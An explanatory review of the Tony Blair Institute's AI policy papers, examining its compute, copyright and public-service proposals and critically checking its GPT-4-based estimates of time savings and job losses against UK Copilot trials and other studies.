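# The Tony Blair Institute's reports on AI, jobs and public-sector productivity

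## The institute and its policy reports on AI since 2023

The Tony Blair Institute for Global Change (TBI) is a not-for-profit organisation founded in 2016 by Tony Blair, UK prime minister from 1997 to 2007. Its staff publish policy papers and advise governments around the world. Blair, its executive chairman, wrote in his foreword to TBI's *Governing in the Age of AI* (2024) that he "is a politician and runs an Institute advising government leaders".

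Since February 2023 TBI has published papers urging Britain to adopt AI quickly, covering research laboratories, computing power, the running of the civil service and copyright law. In 2024 TBI estimated that AI could save a fifth of public-sector workers' time and could displace between one and three million UK jobs.

### Building AI at home

Blair put his name to the first papers alongside William Hague, who led the Conservative Party against him from 1997 to 2001. They published *A New National Purpose* (Blair and Hague, 2023) on 22 February 2023, less than three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It set out a science and technology programme that they hoped would survive any change of government. The published version names no other authors, though Tom Westgarth called it "our report" in an online summary, *Science and tech policy agenda*.

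They argued that Britain had gone through almost 15 years of stagnant productivity and was slipping in the fields that would matter most. On AI, they cited Britain's 1.3 per cent share of the computing power in the world's top 500 supercomputers, which was smaller than Finland's or Italy's. They blamed the way the state spends money as much as the amount. They said the Treasury audits research as it would a road or a hospital, although nobody can know in advance what research will find.

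Much of the paper concerns pensions, planning and digital identity. For research, Blair and Hague wanted a network of "Lovelace Disruptive Innovation Laboratories", which would put scientists and engineers under one roof as Bell Labs once did. They also wanted far more money for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government funder of high-risk science whose budget of £200 million a year was about a fortieth of US spending on similar agencies. They thought the state should own general-purpose AI systems of the ChatGPT kind. Ministers would buy the first ones through a consortium of British firms and meanwhile set up a public laboratory modelled on OpenAI and DeepMind. They gave less space to safety, proposing that Britain lead an international scientific effort, similar to the CERN particle-physics laboratory, to develop AI under democratic control.

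By June 2023, the institute had published a paper devoted to AI. *A New National Purpose: AI Promises a World-Leading Future of Britain* (Blair and Hague, 2023) criticised the government's advisers for missing the transformer, the neural-network design behind modern language models, and for overlooking the models until ChatGPT made the news. It also argued that Britain relied too heavily on one American-owned company, Google DeepMind. Benedict Macon-Cooney, James Phillips, Luke Stanley and Tom Westgarth wrote the paper.

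Blair and Hague argued that Britain needed far more compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. The government planned a national research resource of 3,000 AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train models. Blair and Hague estimated that this was a tenth of what OpenAI had used for a single model, and asked for 30,000. The government also planned to have an exascale computer, which performs a billion billion calculations a second, by 2026. That would let the entire British state train roughly one model of GPT-4's size, four years after OpenAI had done it. Blair and Hague wanted the machine within a year, using rented time if necessary. The compute used for leading models was then doubling about every six months, a rate that would multiply it a millionfold in ten years. They doubted that this pace would fully hold, but did not think Britain could plan as if the growth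 would stop.

Their main proposal was Sentinel, a placeholder name for a national laboratory that would test advanced AI systems and work out how to control them. AI companies would give it access to their code and models, at first by pledge and later perhaps by law. Sentinel would design the safety tests and keep some of them secret, so that nobody could train a model to pass. It would use its findings to advise regulators, on the principle that "regulation is research; research is regulation". Within five years it would become the technical core of an international regulator like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Blair and Hague cited DeepMind's former budget of about £1 billion a year as a reference point, and said it would be better to fund nothing than to fund a laboratory too small to matter. They also proposed winding down the AI work of the Alan Turing Institute, the national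 institute for data science and AI, and moving the money to Sentinel.

Blair and Hague also proposed that researchers accept more outside scrutiny in return for more of the national computing resource. Cloud companies would check their largest customers, as banks check theirs, and laboratories would report any training run above a threshold, such as the compute used for GPT-4. Blair and Hague asked the government to consider which AI abilities might need outright international bans, and listed strategic deception, self-replication and the impersonation of real people without permission. They suspected that "agentic" AI, systems that act by themselves towards a goal, might prove too dangerous to develop to a high level.

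The same paper recommended lighter regulation than the European Union's and, in the near term, broad alignment with American standards. Those aims are compatible only if Sentinel works. Light regulation is easier to defend when the regulator can examine the models, but in its early years Sentinel would have had access only to what companies chose to share.

Blair and William Hague continued their series with a third paper, on biotechnology, which Hague's website dates to January 2024. A later paper, on AI in British research, called for UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of science, to set up a central AI function and approve projects faster, as Times Higher Education reported in *Blair calls for UK to create new 'global talent AI visa'*.

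### Measuring access to computing power

TBI widened its argument about compute from Britain to the world in *State of Compute Access* (2023). TBI's web page dates the report 7 December 2023, although its own follow-up puts publication in November. Omdia, a technology research firm, audited 55 countries for the report on 25 indicators in seven categories. The UK is in a group of "established powers" with Canada, France, Germany and Japan, behind the United States and China.

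TBI defined compute broadly, as the ability to store, process and transfer data at scale, so its indicators cover power cuts, subsea cables, training courses and the supply of software engineers as well as chips and supercomputers. This breadth supports the report's most useful advice, which is about the order in which to invest. A country with an unreliable grid gains more from fixing the grid than from buying a supercomputer.

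The "digital divide" in the subtitle is the gap between countries that have this whole chain and countries that lack parts of it. The Tony Blair Institute found that Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offered local access to parallel computing, which AI training needs, in 23 per cent of the countries, while none of them did in 47 per cent. Governments also trailed companies. Meta had bought 30 times as many of Nvidia's H100 chips as the British government had obtained for its national research resource. TBI proposed that poorer countries share machines regionally, as European states do through a joint supercomputing programme, and that donors and technology companies pay into a compute development fund. It also proposed that advanced countries offer access to public machines in exchange for responsible practices.

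An audit like this covers only what lies within a country's borders, so it misses computing power that researchers rent abroad. TBI noted that some researchers without a local data centre do this, on terms that foreign companies set. The steering committee included academics, a specialist from the Centre for the Governance of AI and an executive from Oracle, a cloud provider whose co-founder, Larry Ellison, funds TBI.

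The Tony Blair Institute published a second edition, *State of Compute Access 2024*, on 18 November 2024. It covered 67 countries, dropped seven of the old indicators and added four, including clean energy and energy independence. The institute put the UK among the countries that had slowed down, and blamed planning bureaucracy for holding back both power supply and data centres. The two editions are hard to compare because the indicators changed and because China no longer declares its new supercomputers to the international rankings.

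### AI inside government

On 20 May 2024, weeks before a general election, TBI published a report on what the British state could do with AI, after earlier work on who builds it. TBI produced the report with Faculty, a British company that builds AI systems for clients including the National Health Service. Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, signed the foreword with Blair, and Macon-Cooney was listed first among eleven contributors.

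The Tony Blair Institute and Faculty described public services as stuck in a "doom loop". Work that depends on people gets more expensive over time because wages have to keep up with those in industries where machines raise output. Governments respond by holding down pay and putting off investment. Staff leave, backlogs grow, and the remaining staff have less time for each case. The institute argued that AI could break the loop where higher spending or cuts could not, and estimated the possible gain at £40 billion a year.

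The plan centred on an "AI Mission Control" in Number 10, which would merge the government's existing digital and AI teams under a chief executive who reported to the prime minister. Its four units would handle strategy, experiments, civil-service careers and data. TBI wanted the next government to begin within 100 days by putting a Treasury minister in charge of digital policy, paying AI specialists at least 75 per cent of the market rate and obliging every department to make its data available to the others. It also wanted the National Audit Office, which checks public spending, to accept that some projects in a portfolio will fail.

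Mission Control would then build towards three systems for 2030. Citizens would have a digital assistant that found the services they were entitled to and filled in the forms. Ministers would test policies on a "National Policy Twin", a computer model using data from across government. Officials would work alongside AI tools under a rule TBI called "earned autonomy". A new tool would at first shadow an official, with each deciding the same cases separately. Once the tool had proved accurate, it would propose decisions for an official to sign. A mature system would settle most cases by itself, and officials would review a random tenth of them.

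Faculty contributed to the paper and, as a likely supplier, stood to gain from some of its advice, though that does not make the advice wrong. The paper advised ministers to bring in private AI firms for most of the thousands of tools departments would need. One of its success stories was a system Faculty had built to forecast demand for hospital beds during the pandemic.

Of the time savings that the Tony Blair Institute (TBI) claims for AI, those on public consultations are the easiest to check. According to the government's own AI team, 25 analysts need three months to work through 30,000 responses and write a report. TBI based its estimate of the speed-up on Verian, a social research company whose analysts used to review three interview transcripts a day and could review 20 with AI summaries, nearly seven times as many. Three months contain about 60 working days, so the same speed-up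 would cut the job to nine days. TBI claimed a cut to 12 days, which would reduce the labour from 1,500 analyst-days to 300, a saving of 80 per cent. It estimated that departments could also cut their costs by 80 per cent across about 750 consultations a year, saving up to £65.8 million.

The arithmetic is correct, but it is doubtful that what holds for transcripts also holds for consultations. English courts expect a public body to consider responses conscientiously, so somebody has to check that the summaries have missed nothing important. The longer this takes, the smaller the 80 per cent saving becomes.

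The Tony Blair Institute's estimate for disability benefits is weaker because it relies on results from the National Crime Agency, which used AI to sort referrals about organised crime. TBI described the result both as a 90 per cent increase in productivity and as a 90 per cent cut in processing time. The first would let the same staff handle 1.9 times as many cases, the second ten times as many. TBI applied the lower figure to the Department for Work and Pensions, which had 290,000 people waiting for a decision on new claims for Personal Independence Payment, a benefit that helps with the costs of long-term illness or disability. It estimated that the department would clear the backlog in three months if throughput rose by 90 per cent, or in ten months if it rose by 30 per cent. TBI said that better prioritisation alone could do this, without automating any decisions. But prioritisation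 mainly changes who waits longest. It shortens the queue only if each case then takes less work, and results from a crime agency's referrals are poor evidence that disability claims would take less work.

Later in 2024, TBI published another paper on the department, *Reimagining the UK Department for Work and Pensions*, about redesigning it around AI. *Reimagining Local Government*, published in 2025, discusses the same kind of redesign for councils. Both papers are part of the *Governing in the Age of AI* series.

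### Copyright and training data

Developers train AI models on enormous numbers of copied works, many of them under copyright. British law has long let people copy works for computer analysis without a licence, but only for non-commercial research. In December 2024 the government proposed extending this text-and-data-mining exception to commercial AI training, while letting copyright owners opt out.

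The Tony Blair Institute (TBI) backed the plan at the start of April 2025 in *Rebooting Copyright*, calling it "a good starting point" that would allow AI development in Britain and give rights holders more control over their data, though it conceded that the plan would be hard to implement and enforce. The Innovator reported in *Focus On AI* that TBI also argued developers would struggle to license everything they train on, because ownership is scattered across so many people. Milmo (2025), in *Blair thinktank says UK must relax AI policy or risk US ties*, quoted TBI's view that Britain could hardly enforce strict rules "without straining the transatlantic relationship" unless the United States had similar ones. A leaked draft had apparently gone further. In *Artists must find ways of adapting to AI using their work*, a hostile account of the draft, BusinessGhana reported that it compared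 AI training to the inspiration artists take from one another without paying.

The comparison was unlikely to please artists. More than a thousand musicians had already released a silent album that February to protest the government's plan. They object partly over money and partly because an opt-out requires them to act, since a songwriter who does nothing has in effect agreed. She can mark her own website, but not the many other sites that hold copies of her songs, and a recording is hard to remove from a model that has already been trained on it. Publishers objected too. Corbidge (2025), in *A new report which supports AI looting is parking a think tank*, thought the report's worst flaw was its assumption that creativity can be bottled.

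The University of Cambridge's *AI, copyright and productivity in the creative industries* made a more measured objection. It urged the government not to move towards a copyright exception, with or without an opt-out, before it had a robust economic analysis of the effect on creative industries.

The Tony Blair Institute's *Outdated copyright laws won't support creative sector in age of AI* told the government to go ahead with the copyright exception for AI training, and to help the arts by creating a Centre for AI and Creative Industries where the two sides could work together. Fernando Garibay, the music producer who wrote the report's foreword, said there was "no inherent opposition between technology and the creative industries". He may be right, but the musicians objected to unpaid use of their work, and a centre for collaboration does not pay them for it. Onward, a centre-right think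 tank, took TBI's side in *Permission to Learn*, arguing that training on a work neither reproduces it nor replaces it in the market, so there is no reason for copyright to forbid it. Rights holders would first dispute the claim about the market, since a model trained on stock photographs or library music can compete with both.

Parliament put off the decision in the Data (Use and Access) Act, which became law in June 2025 and left the existing exception limited to non-commercial research. The Act omitted a duty on developers to disclose the works they train on, which the House of Lords had repeatedly tried to add. It required ministers to publish an economic assessment of the options within nine months, which was close to what the Cambridge researchers had wanted done first.

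### The risk of waiting

All these proposals rest on the belief that Britain has more to fear from adopting AI slowly than from adopting it fast. Blair and Warner say this most plainly in their 2024 foreword for the Tony Blair Institute (TBI), where they argue that investing in AI is for the most part "low-risk, high-reward" and that inaction may cost more than acting. The papers differ on what Britain stands to lose. In 2023 the concern was its place among the countries that build AI and write its rules, but by 2025 TBI had largely given up on Britain being one of the builders. In *AI scepticism threatens UK's 'superpower' ambitions, says Tony Blair Institute*, Computing reported that Jakob Mökander, TBI's director of science and technology policy, thought Britain had little chance of competing with the United States and China in developing AI and should aim to lead in adopting it. He saw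 the public as the obstacle. In TBI's survey of more than 3,700 adults, 38 per cent regarded AI mainly as an economic risk and 20 per cent as an opportunity.

TBI's treatment of safety changed along with the aim. In June 2023, one risk Blair and Hague listed was that AI systems smarter than people might seize "ultimate control", and they wanted Sentinel to be able to help coordinate a slowdown. That winter's compute report still mentioned misaligned systems and biological weapons. A year after the Sentinel proposal, the dangers discussed in a paper about public services were unfair or unexplained decisions, which TBI called "important but solvable matters". The paper proposed representative training data, constant checks for bias, a right to opt out of automated decisions and a named official accountable for each one.

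Some narrowing of focus is natural, since a benefits system poses different dangers from a frontier laboratory. But whether a system is "low-risk" also depends on which harms one counts. The 2024 cost estimate covers salaries, data, software and compute, but not the cost of wrong decisions. Under earned autonomy, a mature system would decide most routine cases, and officials would review only one in ten of those decisions, plus any the citizen objected to.

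## How the institute estimated AI savings in the public sector

The Tony Blair Institute published its main estimate of public-sector savings in *The Potential Impact of AI on the Public-Sector Workforce* on 9 July 2024, five days after Labour won the general election. The institute explained how it reached its figure of a fifth of public-sector workers' time that AI could save, and estimated that ministers could turn most of that time into savings of £37 billion a year after costs.

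The institute used a language model to estimate how much time AI could save on each of thousands of work tasks. It then added up the estimates by occupation and valued the hours saved at what the government pays for them.

### From tasks to hours

The tasks came from O\*NET, a US government database that breaks more than 900 occupations into nearly 20,000 work tasks. Economists use it to study automation because machines more often take over parts of a job than all of it. In 2023 researchers had human annotators and GPT-4, the model then behind ChatGPT, apply a written rubric to O\*NET tasks to measure "exposure", a rough indicator of economic impact that covers both workers AI helps and workers it replaces. TBI wanted the model to give a more precise measure, an estimate of hours saved.

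GPT-4 did poorly on some sample tasks when the analysts first tried it without guidance, so they split the question into stages, according to a passage from the paper quoted in PC Gamer's *The Tony Blair Insitute 'did not simply ask ChatGPT for the results'* (2024). GPT-4 first sorted all 19,281 tasks by several features that affect whether AI could do them. The analysts used the answers to make an initial judgement about each task, which they included in a second prompt. GPT-4 then estimated how much time AI would save and which type of tool would save it. The estimate covers tools ranging from language models to sensors and advanced robots.

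Next, the analysts combined the task scores into a figure for each occupation, giving some tasks more weight than others. Suppose a clerk spends 50 per cent of the week on correspondence, 30 per cent on visitors and 20 per cent on filing. If AI saves 40 per cent of the time spent on correspondence, none of the time spent on visitors and 10 per cent of the time spent on filing, it saves 22 per cent of the clerk's time overall. The institute matched the occupations to the Labour Force Survey, the UK household survey that shows how many people work in each occupation and sector. It estimated that AI could partly automate more than 40 per cent of public-sector tasks and save a fifth of all working time. If the tasks are of similar length, AI would have to save, on average, about half the time spent on the tasks it partly automates.

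American data is a weak basis for a British total. O\*NET gives one list of tasks per occupation, although two people with the same job title may do quite different work. *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025) proposes a British index based instead on surveys in which workers report how important each task is in their own job. Differences between individuals may partly cancel out across 6 million employees, but if British teachers or benefits officers spend their weeks differently from American ones, the resulting error does not cancel out and affects the total.

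### From hours to money

Saved time lowers the wage bill only if the government then employs fewer people. The Tony Blair Institute assumed that the government would not cut staff in professions already short of them, including doctors, nurses, care workers and teachers of maths, science and languages. Instead, the 2.3 million people in these jobs would work less unpaid overtime and provide a better service. Leaving them out of the estimate reduced the saving from a fifth of public-sector time to a sixth.

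That reduction is surprisingly small, given that the excluded workers make up nearly two-fifths of the public sector's almost 6 million employees. Because they account for only about a sixth of the time saved, AI would have to save them less than a tenth of their time and everyone else more than a quarter, if everyone works similar hours. The financial case therefore depends on very large savings among the remaining workers, who number roughly 3.6 million.

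TBI converted the time saved into money by multiplying the share of time saved, about a sixth, by the public-sector wage bill, which was £240 billion in 2022–23. A sixth of that is £40 billion. TBI's figure is £41 billion, presumably because the unrounded share is slightly above a sixth. That equals 1.5 per cent of GDP, and TBI assumes that the public sector uses AI "to its fullest possible extent".

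TBI then subtracted the cost of technology, better data systems, training, specialist staff and redundancy pay. It expected these costs to average £4 billion a year in the parliament that had just begun and £7 billion a year in the next, then settle at about £4 billion a year in running costs. Subtracting £4 billion from £41 billion leaves the £37 billion, and dividing £41 billion by £4 billion gives a benefit-cost ratio of about 10:1. The published ratio is 9:1 "in aggregate", probably because it includes the costs of the early years.

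The ratio is much lower at first because costs arrive before most of the savings. TBI estimated a cumulative net saving of £15 billion after five years. Costs over that time would be about £20 billion, so gross savings must be about £35 billion, which gives roughly the 1.8:1 ratio that TBI reported. In *Blair pushes potential for AI to reduce public sector workforce costs*, Dunton (2024) put annual savings at £10 billion by the end of the first parliament and £34 billion by the end of the second. TBI called this rollout ambitious. Government IT projects with a narrower scope typically take nearly four years, and the timetable relied on the "AI Mission Control" that TBI had proposed in May.

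The published job losses do not quite match. In its summary, TBI estimates that the workforce would shrink by around a sixth, "equivalent to around a million workers". That is a sixth of the headcount, whereas a sixth of the 5 million full-time equivalents would be about 830,000. Dunton reported 1.15 million job losses over two decades, although the article's subheading gives the period as two parliaments. The most likely explanation is that the larger number is a running total of redundancies over twenty years and the smaller one is a rounded share of today's workforce. The redundancy payments would cost about £24 billion, or about £21,000 per job.

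The Tony Blair Institute (TBI) also left ministers the option of keeping the workers. It calculated that savings worth 1 per cent of GDP would pay for an NHS workforce about a third larger. If ministers saved the money instead, public debt in 2050 would be 27 percentage points of GDP lower than in TBI's baseline.

TBI tested the result against different assumptions about the cost and speed of the rollout and found the net benefits "only somewhat sensitive" to them, as expected when savings are ten times running costs. The time saving matters far more, since halving it reduces the annual net gain from £37 billion to about £16.5 billion. Even so, a cut of less than 2 per cent in the wage bill would cover AI's long-run running costs. Investing could therefore still be worthwhile if GPT-4's scores were badly wrong, though the headline figure would no longer hold.

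### The dispute over using ChatGPT

The day after Blair presented the research, 404 Media's *AI Finds That AI Is Great In New Garbage Research* reported that the prediction came largely from GPT-4, and that TBI had used the model after deciding that interviewing experts would be too hard. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, told the site that the analysts might as well have consulted a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers. She also didn't think a second round of prompting helped, saying that "no amount of remixing will turn it into a sound empirical basis", a remark PC Gamer also quoted.

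TBI replied that it "did not simply ask ChatGPT for the results". A spokesperson told PC Gamer that the analysts had written a rubric for classifying tasks and refined it on about 200 of them, comparing the model's output with expert assessments and published studies, including a 2023 experiment by Noy and Zhang. The spokesperson said they then applied the rubric to the full database and ran further checks. Blair told the conference that there was "no definitive precision" in such figures.

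Accounts differ on how the analysts prepared the model. The spokesperson said that TBI had "trained a version of ChatGPT by prompting it", but Gilbert + Tobin's *Blair report on AI's impact on labour markets*, a law firm's summary of TBI's later report on employment, describes GPT-4 as "fine-tuned". Fine-tuning changes a model's internal settings by training it on further examples, whereas a prompt only gives it instructions. If the analysts used only prompts, as the spokesperson's account suggests, the experts' judgements shaped the rules but did not change GPT-4 itself. The 200 test tasks were also only about 1% of those it later scored.

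In the paper, the Tony Blair Institute had defended the method by describing studies of this kind as using ChatGPT as "a form of the wisdom of the crowd", since the model's training data reflects the accumulated knowledge of a great many people. Crowds often guess well, but mainly because their members make different mistakes, which cancel out. If a single model is too optimistic about AI, the same bias can affect all 19,281 of its answers, and averaging them won't remove it. Bender's comparison goes too far in the other direction. GPT-4's answers are not random, and they surely reflect the fact that AI helps more with drafting a letter than with bathing a patient. However, only measurement can settle whether the savings it estimates are the right size.

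In its one comparison with an experiment, TBI's method gave time savings of 24.7 per cent for management analysts and 19.5 per cent for project-management specialists, which TBI called "very close" to the experiment's results on related tasks. *The Impact of AI on the Labour Market* (Gorsky, 2024), a later TBI report, repeated the check in its technical annex. But the check covers only two office occupations out of more than 900, and neither resembles teaching or nursing. The close match is also odd, because the saving for a whole occupation should be smaller than the saving in an experiment. An experiment measures the tasks its designers choose, while an occupation also includes meetings, site visits and other work that AI speeds up less.

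### Time that AI could support

A study from the Alan Turing Institute approached the question using diaries kept by British public-sector workers. In a pilot survey run by the Office for National Statistics, the workers recorded their activities online over two 24-hour periods and said what they thought of them (Nguyen, 2025, *Working time in the public sector*). Nguyen saw significant scope for improvement in the tasks that workers considered unimportant.

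*Mapping the potential* (Onslow, Poletaev and colleagues, 2025) compared the recorded activities with what generative AI could do. It found that public-sector staff spent about 41 per cent of their time on activities that the technology could support. The share was 49 per cent in education and 33 per cent in healthcare, and it was higher for staff away from the front line (46 per cent) than for frontline staff (38 per cent).

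The 41 per cent figure is the share of public-sector time spent on activities that generative AI could support, while TBI's estimate of a fifth is the share of time that AI could save. If a social worker spends an hour on case notes, the whole hour counts towards the 41 per cent. But if AI drafts the notes and she needs 50 minutes to correct them, it saves only ten minutes. To free a fifth of all public-sector time, generative AI would have to cut the time spent on the activities in the 41 per cent by about half. TBI's own figures imply a similar reduction, though TBI also counted robots and other tools. The diaries give some support to TBI's view of how widely AI might be useful, but they are not evidence of how much time it would save.

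For a smaller project, the UK Statistics Authority's *National Statistician’s Independent Review of the Measurement of Public Services Productivity* commissioned the Turing Institute to look for good uses for AI at the Department for Transport. The researchers interviewed senior civil servants about frequent, repetitive work, then chose two processes that seemed likely to bring gains in the short term: answering internal questions about recruitment, and answering policy questions for briefings and ministers' letters.

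### Trials of AI assistants

The largest test of AI in the civil service began less than three months after TBI's paper appeared. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) covered 20,000 government employees who were given Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for email, documents and meetings, from the end of September to the end of December 2024. Users reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. That is nearly 6 per cent of a seven-and-a-half-hour day, whereas the one-fifth saving TBI estimated would be 90 minutes.

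The average time saving comes from 7,115 survey responses. Participants chose a range of minutes, and the Government Digital Service used the middle of each range, counting the top one as 60 minutes. Seventeen per cent noticed no clear saving. The trial had no comparison group, and the officials who ran it advised readers to consider the figures alongside other research on the value of self-reported savings. The ministerial statement to UK Parliament (2025) was less cautious and called the methodology "robust". A press release from DSIT, the science and technology department, described the savings as averaged across all 20,000 participants, although nearly two-thirds of them had not answered the survey. TBI told Computer Weekly that the trial was "yet more evidence" that AI could save billions, and called for widespread deployment.

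The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) examined time savings in more detail. The department gave out 1,000 licences, about 70 per cent to volunteers and the rest to staff chosen at random. It analysed 300 diaries in which users recorded each task they had done with Copilot and guessed how long it would have taken without it. The evaluators then counted the time as a loss when a user discarded Copilot's output or did a task only because the tool was available. The saving per task fell from 1.6 hours to 0.8 for summarising research, and from 2.1 hours to 0.5 for brainstorming. Scheduling took longer with Copilot than without it.

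They also watched eleven people work, six with Copilot and five without, and had a second analyst mark the results without knowing who had used Copilot.

| Task | Time with Copilot (min:sec) | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot (out of 5) | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4 |
| Making slides | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5 |
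| Analysing data in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

Copilot users finished the slides nearly eight minutes sooner but made far more mistakes, which somebody would have to correct, so counting only the minutes saved can overstate the benefit. The evaluators acknowledged that eleven people were too few to draw firm conclusions.

The Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that time savings had raised productivity, and colleagues without Copilot had noticed no improvement in those who had it. The evaluators said that productivity had not been a key aim of their study and that they had collected little data on it, so this is weak evidence that Copilot made no difference. The pilot is more useful for assessing TBI's assumption of full adoption, because only about 30 per cent of licence holders used the tool on an average working day.

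In January 2026 the Department for Work and Pensions published *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial*, which compared survey responses from 1,716 staff with Copilot and 2,535 without. After adjusting for differences in job, grade and enthusiasm for AI, researchers estimated that Copilot saved 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks, or about 4 per cent of a working day. The savings were again self-reported, and the department had not assigned licences at random or measured anything beforehand, so keener or more efficient workers may account for part of the result.

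On the day TBI's paper came out, Blair had told the BBC that AI could automate 40 per cent of the same department's tasks, as Dunton reported. The trial does not refute him, because it tested a general office assistant with head-office staff and not in jobcentres, whereas TBI had in mind systems built into claims processing. The software also dated from late 2024, and AI models have improved greatly since. But TBI based its £37 billion on AI's capabilities in 2024 too, and other tools would have to make up the difference between 19 or 26 minutes and 90. In a separate scenario, TBI assumes that improving technology saves a further 1 per cent of workers' time each year, which raises the net gain to 1.9 per cent of GDP by 2050.

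The AI Security Institute, a government research body, has designed a pilot to measure time savings better. It gives UK workers controlled tasks based on common O\*NET work activities, so researchers don't need to ask people how much time they think they saved. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, has pressed for stronger evidence of this sort. In a 2026 briefing reported in Civil Service World's *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'*, it warned that a single estimate can contribute to decisions to spend billions and reshape the jobs of thousands of civil servants. Its work on AI transcription, described in Global Government Forum's *Measuring up*, found large differences in how long professionals spent checking transcripts, so two offices with the same software could save very different amounts of time.

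Even an exact count of the minutes saved would not show how much of the saving is cashable, meaning that it lowers spending. At 26 minutes a day, about 17 people together save one person's working day. A large claims office might reorganise its work and leave a post unfilled, but a policy team of six saves too little time to give up a post. Staff at the Department for Work and Pensions often put the time into project delivery or strategic planning, and some at the Department for Business and Trade used it for training or a lunchtime walk. These uses may well improve their work, but they do not reduce the wage bill.

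## How the institute estimated job losses from AI

TBI examined the private sector in *The Impact of AI on the Labour Market*, published on 8 November 2024. Gorsky used the same GPT-4 method as for the public sector and estimated that full and effective adoption of AI could save 23.8 per cent of private-sector working time. AI could help with about half of private-sector tasks but completely take over very few.

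The time savings are largest in office work. Administrative workers would save 46 per cent of their time and sales workers 33.4 per cent. Telemarketers would save nearly 60 per cent and motorcycle mechanics almost nothing. Workers in banking and finance would save nearly 30 per cent, and those in construction 16 per cent. Most of the saving comes from software, so graduates are more exposed than people with few qualifications, whereas earlier automation mainly hit low- and middle-skilled jobs.

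### From saved time to lost jobs

Britain has nearly 25 million private-sector workers, and saving 23.8 per cent of their time would equal the work of about 6 million people. TBI expects fewer redundancies than that, because firms can also use the saved time to produce more. In its central case, firms turn a quarter of the saved time into job cuts, which gives about 1.5 million lost jobs.

The one-quarter rate comes partly from other studies of AI and partly from how firms have responded to falling demand in recessions. The comparison with recessions is imperfect. Firms often keep staff through a slump because they expect orders to return and don't want to recruit again. They have less reason to do this when AI saves time, because the saving is permanent. But AI also lowers costs, which a recession does not, and a firm with lower costs may find more customers. The true rate could therefore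 be higher or lower than a quarter. Estimated job losses rise or fall in proportion to the rate, so a rate of one half would double them from 1.5 million to 3 million.

For the public sector, TBI had assumed that ministers would turn all the saved time into job cuts, except in professions short of staff. The difference makes some sense, because a company can sell more when its costs fall and a benefits office cannot. But the November estimate covers only private firms, so any public-sector cuts would be in addition to it.

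### Four scenarios

TBI named its four scenarios after winds and considers "tailwind" the most likely. In "jet stream", firms adopt AI faster and new kinds of work appear sooner. In "whirlwind", firms adopt AI just as fast but cut more jobs, and new kinds of work appear slowly. In "breeze", AI falls short of expectations and small firms never find it worthwhile to buy the more advanced tools, so the possible time saving falls to 15.8 per cent. The re-employment lag in the last column is the number of years between firms adopting AI and new kinds of work appearing for the people they let go.

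| Scenario | Jobs displaced | Peak yearly losses | Peak rise in unemployment | GDP gain by 2050 | Re-employment lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailwind | 1.5 million | Nearly 100,000, around 2040 | 340,000 in 2040 | 11% | 5 years |
| Jet stream | 1.5 million | 137,000, mid-2030s | 290,000 in 2035 | Nearly 14% | 3 years |
| Whirlwind | 3 million | 274,000, mid-2030s | 1.5 million, around 2040 | 14% | 10 years |
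| Breeze | 800,000 | About 60,000, mid-2040s | 400,000, late 2040s | About 5% | 10 years |

Euronews (2024) warned that AI could displace between one and three million jobs, then quoted TBI's best guess that unemployment would rise only by the "low hundreds of thousands". The figures are compatible because the first is the total number of people who lose a job over several decades, while the second is the number out of work at any one time. If 100,000 people a year lose their jobs and each takes five years to find new work, 500,000 are unemployed at once. TBI's figure for tailwind is lower, at 340,000, because losses approach 100,000 only in the worst years and rising incomes create some jobs sooner.

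TBI assumes that each 1 per cent rise in productivity raises the demand for labour by 0.57 per cent a year later. It took the figure from a 2019 paper by Victoria Morén and Elias Wändal on how employment responds to economic growth. Economies have often grown because firms hired more people, so employment may well respond less when growth comes from firms needing fewer workers.

The estimated rise in unemployment depends heavily on firms' behaviour and the lag. The jet stream and whirlwind scenarios have the same productivity gains, but unemployment rises by 290,000 at its peak in jet stream and by 1.5 million in whirlwind. Firms in whirlwind turn about half of the saved time into job cuts, which doubles the job losses and would alone raise the peak to roughly 580,000. The longer lag multiplies that figure by about 2.6.

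TBI's central case also assumes a shorter lag than the historical one. For the technical annex, Gorsky compared past US productivity growth with estimates of how quickly new kinds of tasks had appeared, and found a delay of about a decade. Tailwind uses five years, on the grounds that new technologies now spread faster. But faster spread also brings redundancies forward, and does not necessarily make new occupations form sooner. With tailwind's redundancies and the historical ten-year lag, the peak would roughly double, to perhaps 600,000 or 700,000.

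TBI thought the whirlwind scenario unlikely because AI would have to be very good at replacing workers while creating hardly any new products. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet minister, takes the danger more seriously. In September 2026 he warned that jobs could disappear faster than new ones appear, which would reduce tax revenue and raise welfare costs, according to IBTimes UK's *Darren Jones Warns AI Job Shock Could 'Crack' UK Economy* (2026).

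The Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW) fears that much of the AI used in entry-level jobs is "so-so technology", productive enough to be worth buying but not enough to generate demand for new workers. TBI acknowledged that automation had followed this pattern since the 1980s, but expected AI's productivity gains to be too large for a repeat. It did not model what happens if that expectation is wrong and small gains come with many job losses. Its breeze scenario has small gains and few losses, and its whirlwind scenario has large gains and many losses.

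### What other estimates count

Eight months before TBI's report, the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a centre-left think tank, published a much larger figure in *Up to 8 million UK jobs at risk from AI*. It estimated that existing generative AI could affect 11 per cent of tasks, rising to 59 per cent if companies built the technology more deeply into their work. The 8 million is the top of a range, and IPPR also described scenarios with large gains in wages and GDP. TBI cited IPPR's research in support of its one-quarter rate, and its own finding that AI could help with half of private-sector tasks is fairly close to IPPR's 59 per cent. The two think tanks' headline figures differ more than their views of what AI can do. IPPR's figure counts the jobs that could go if things turn out badly, whereas TBI tried to estimate how many jobs firms would actually cut, and when.

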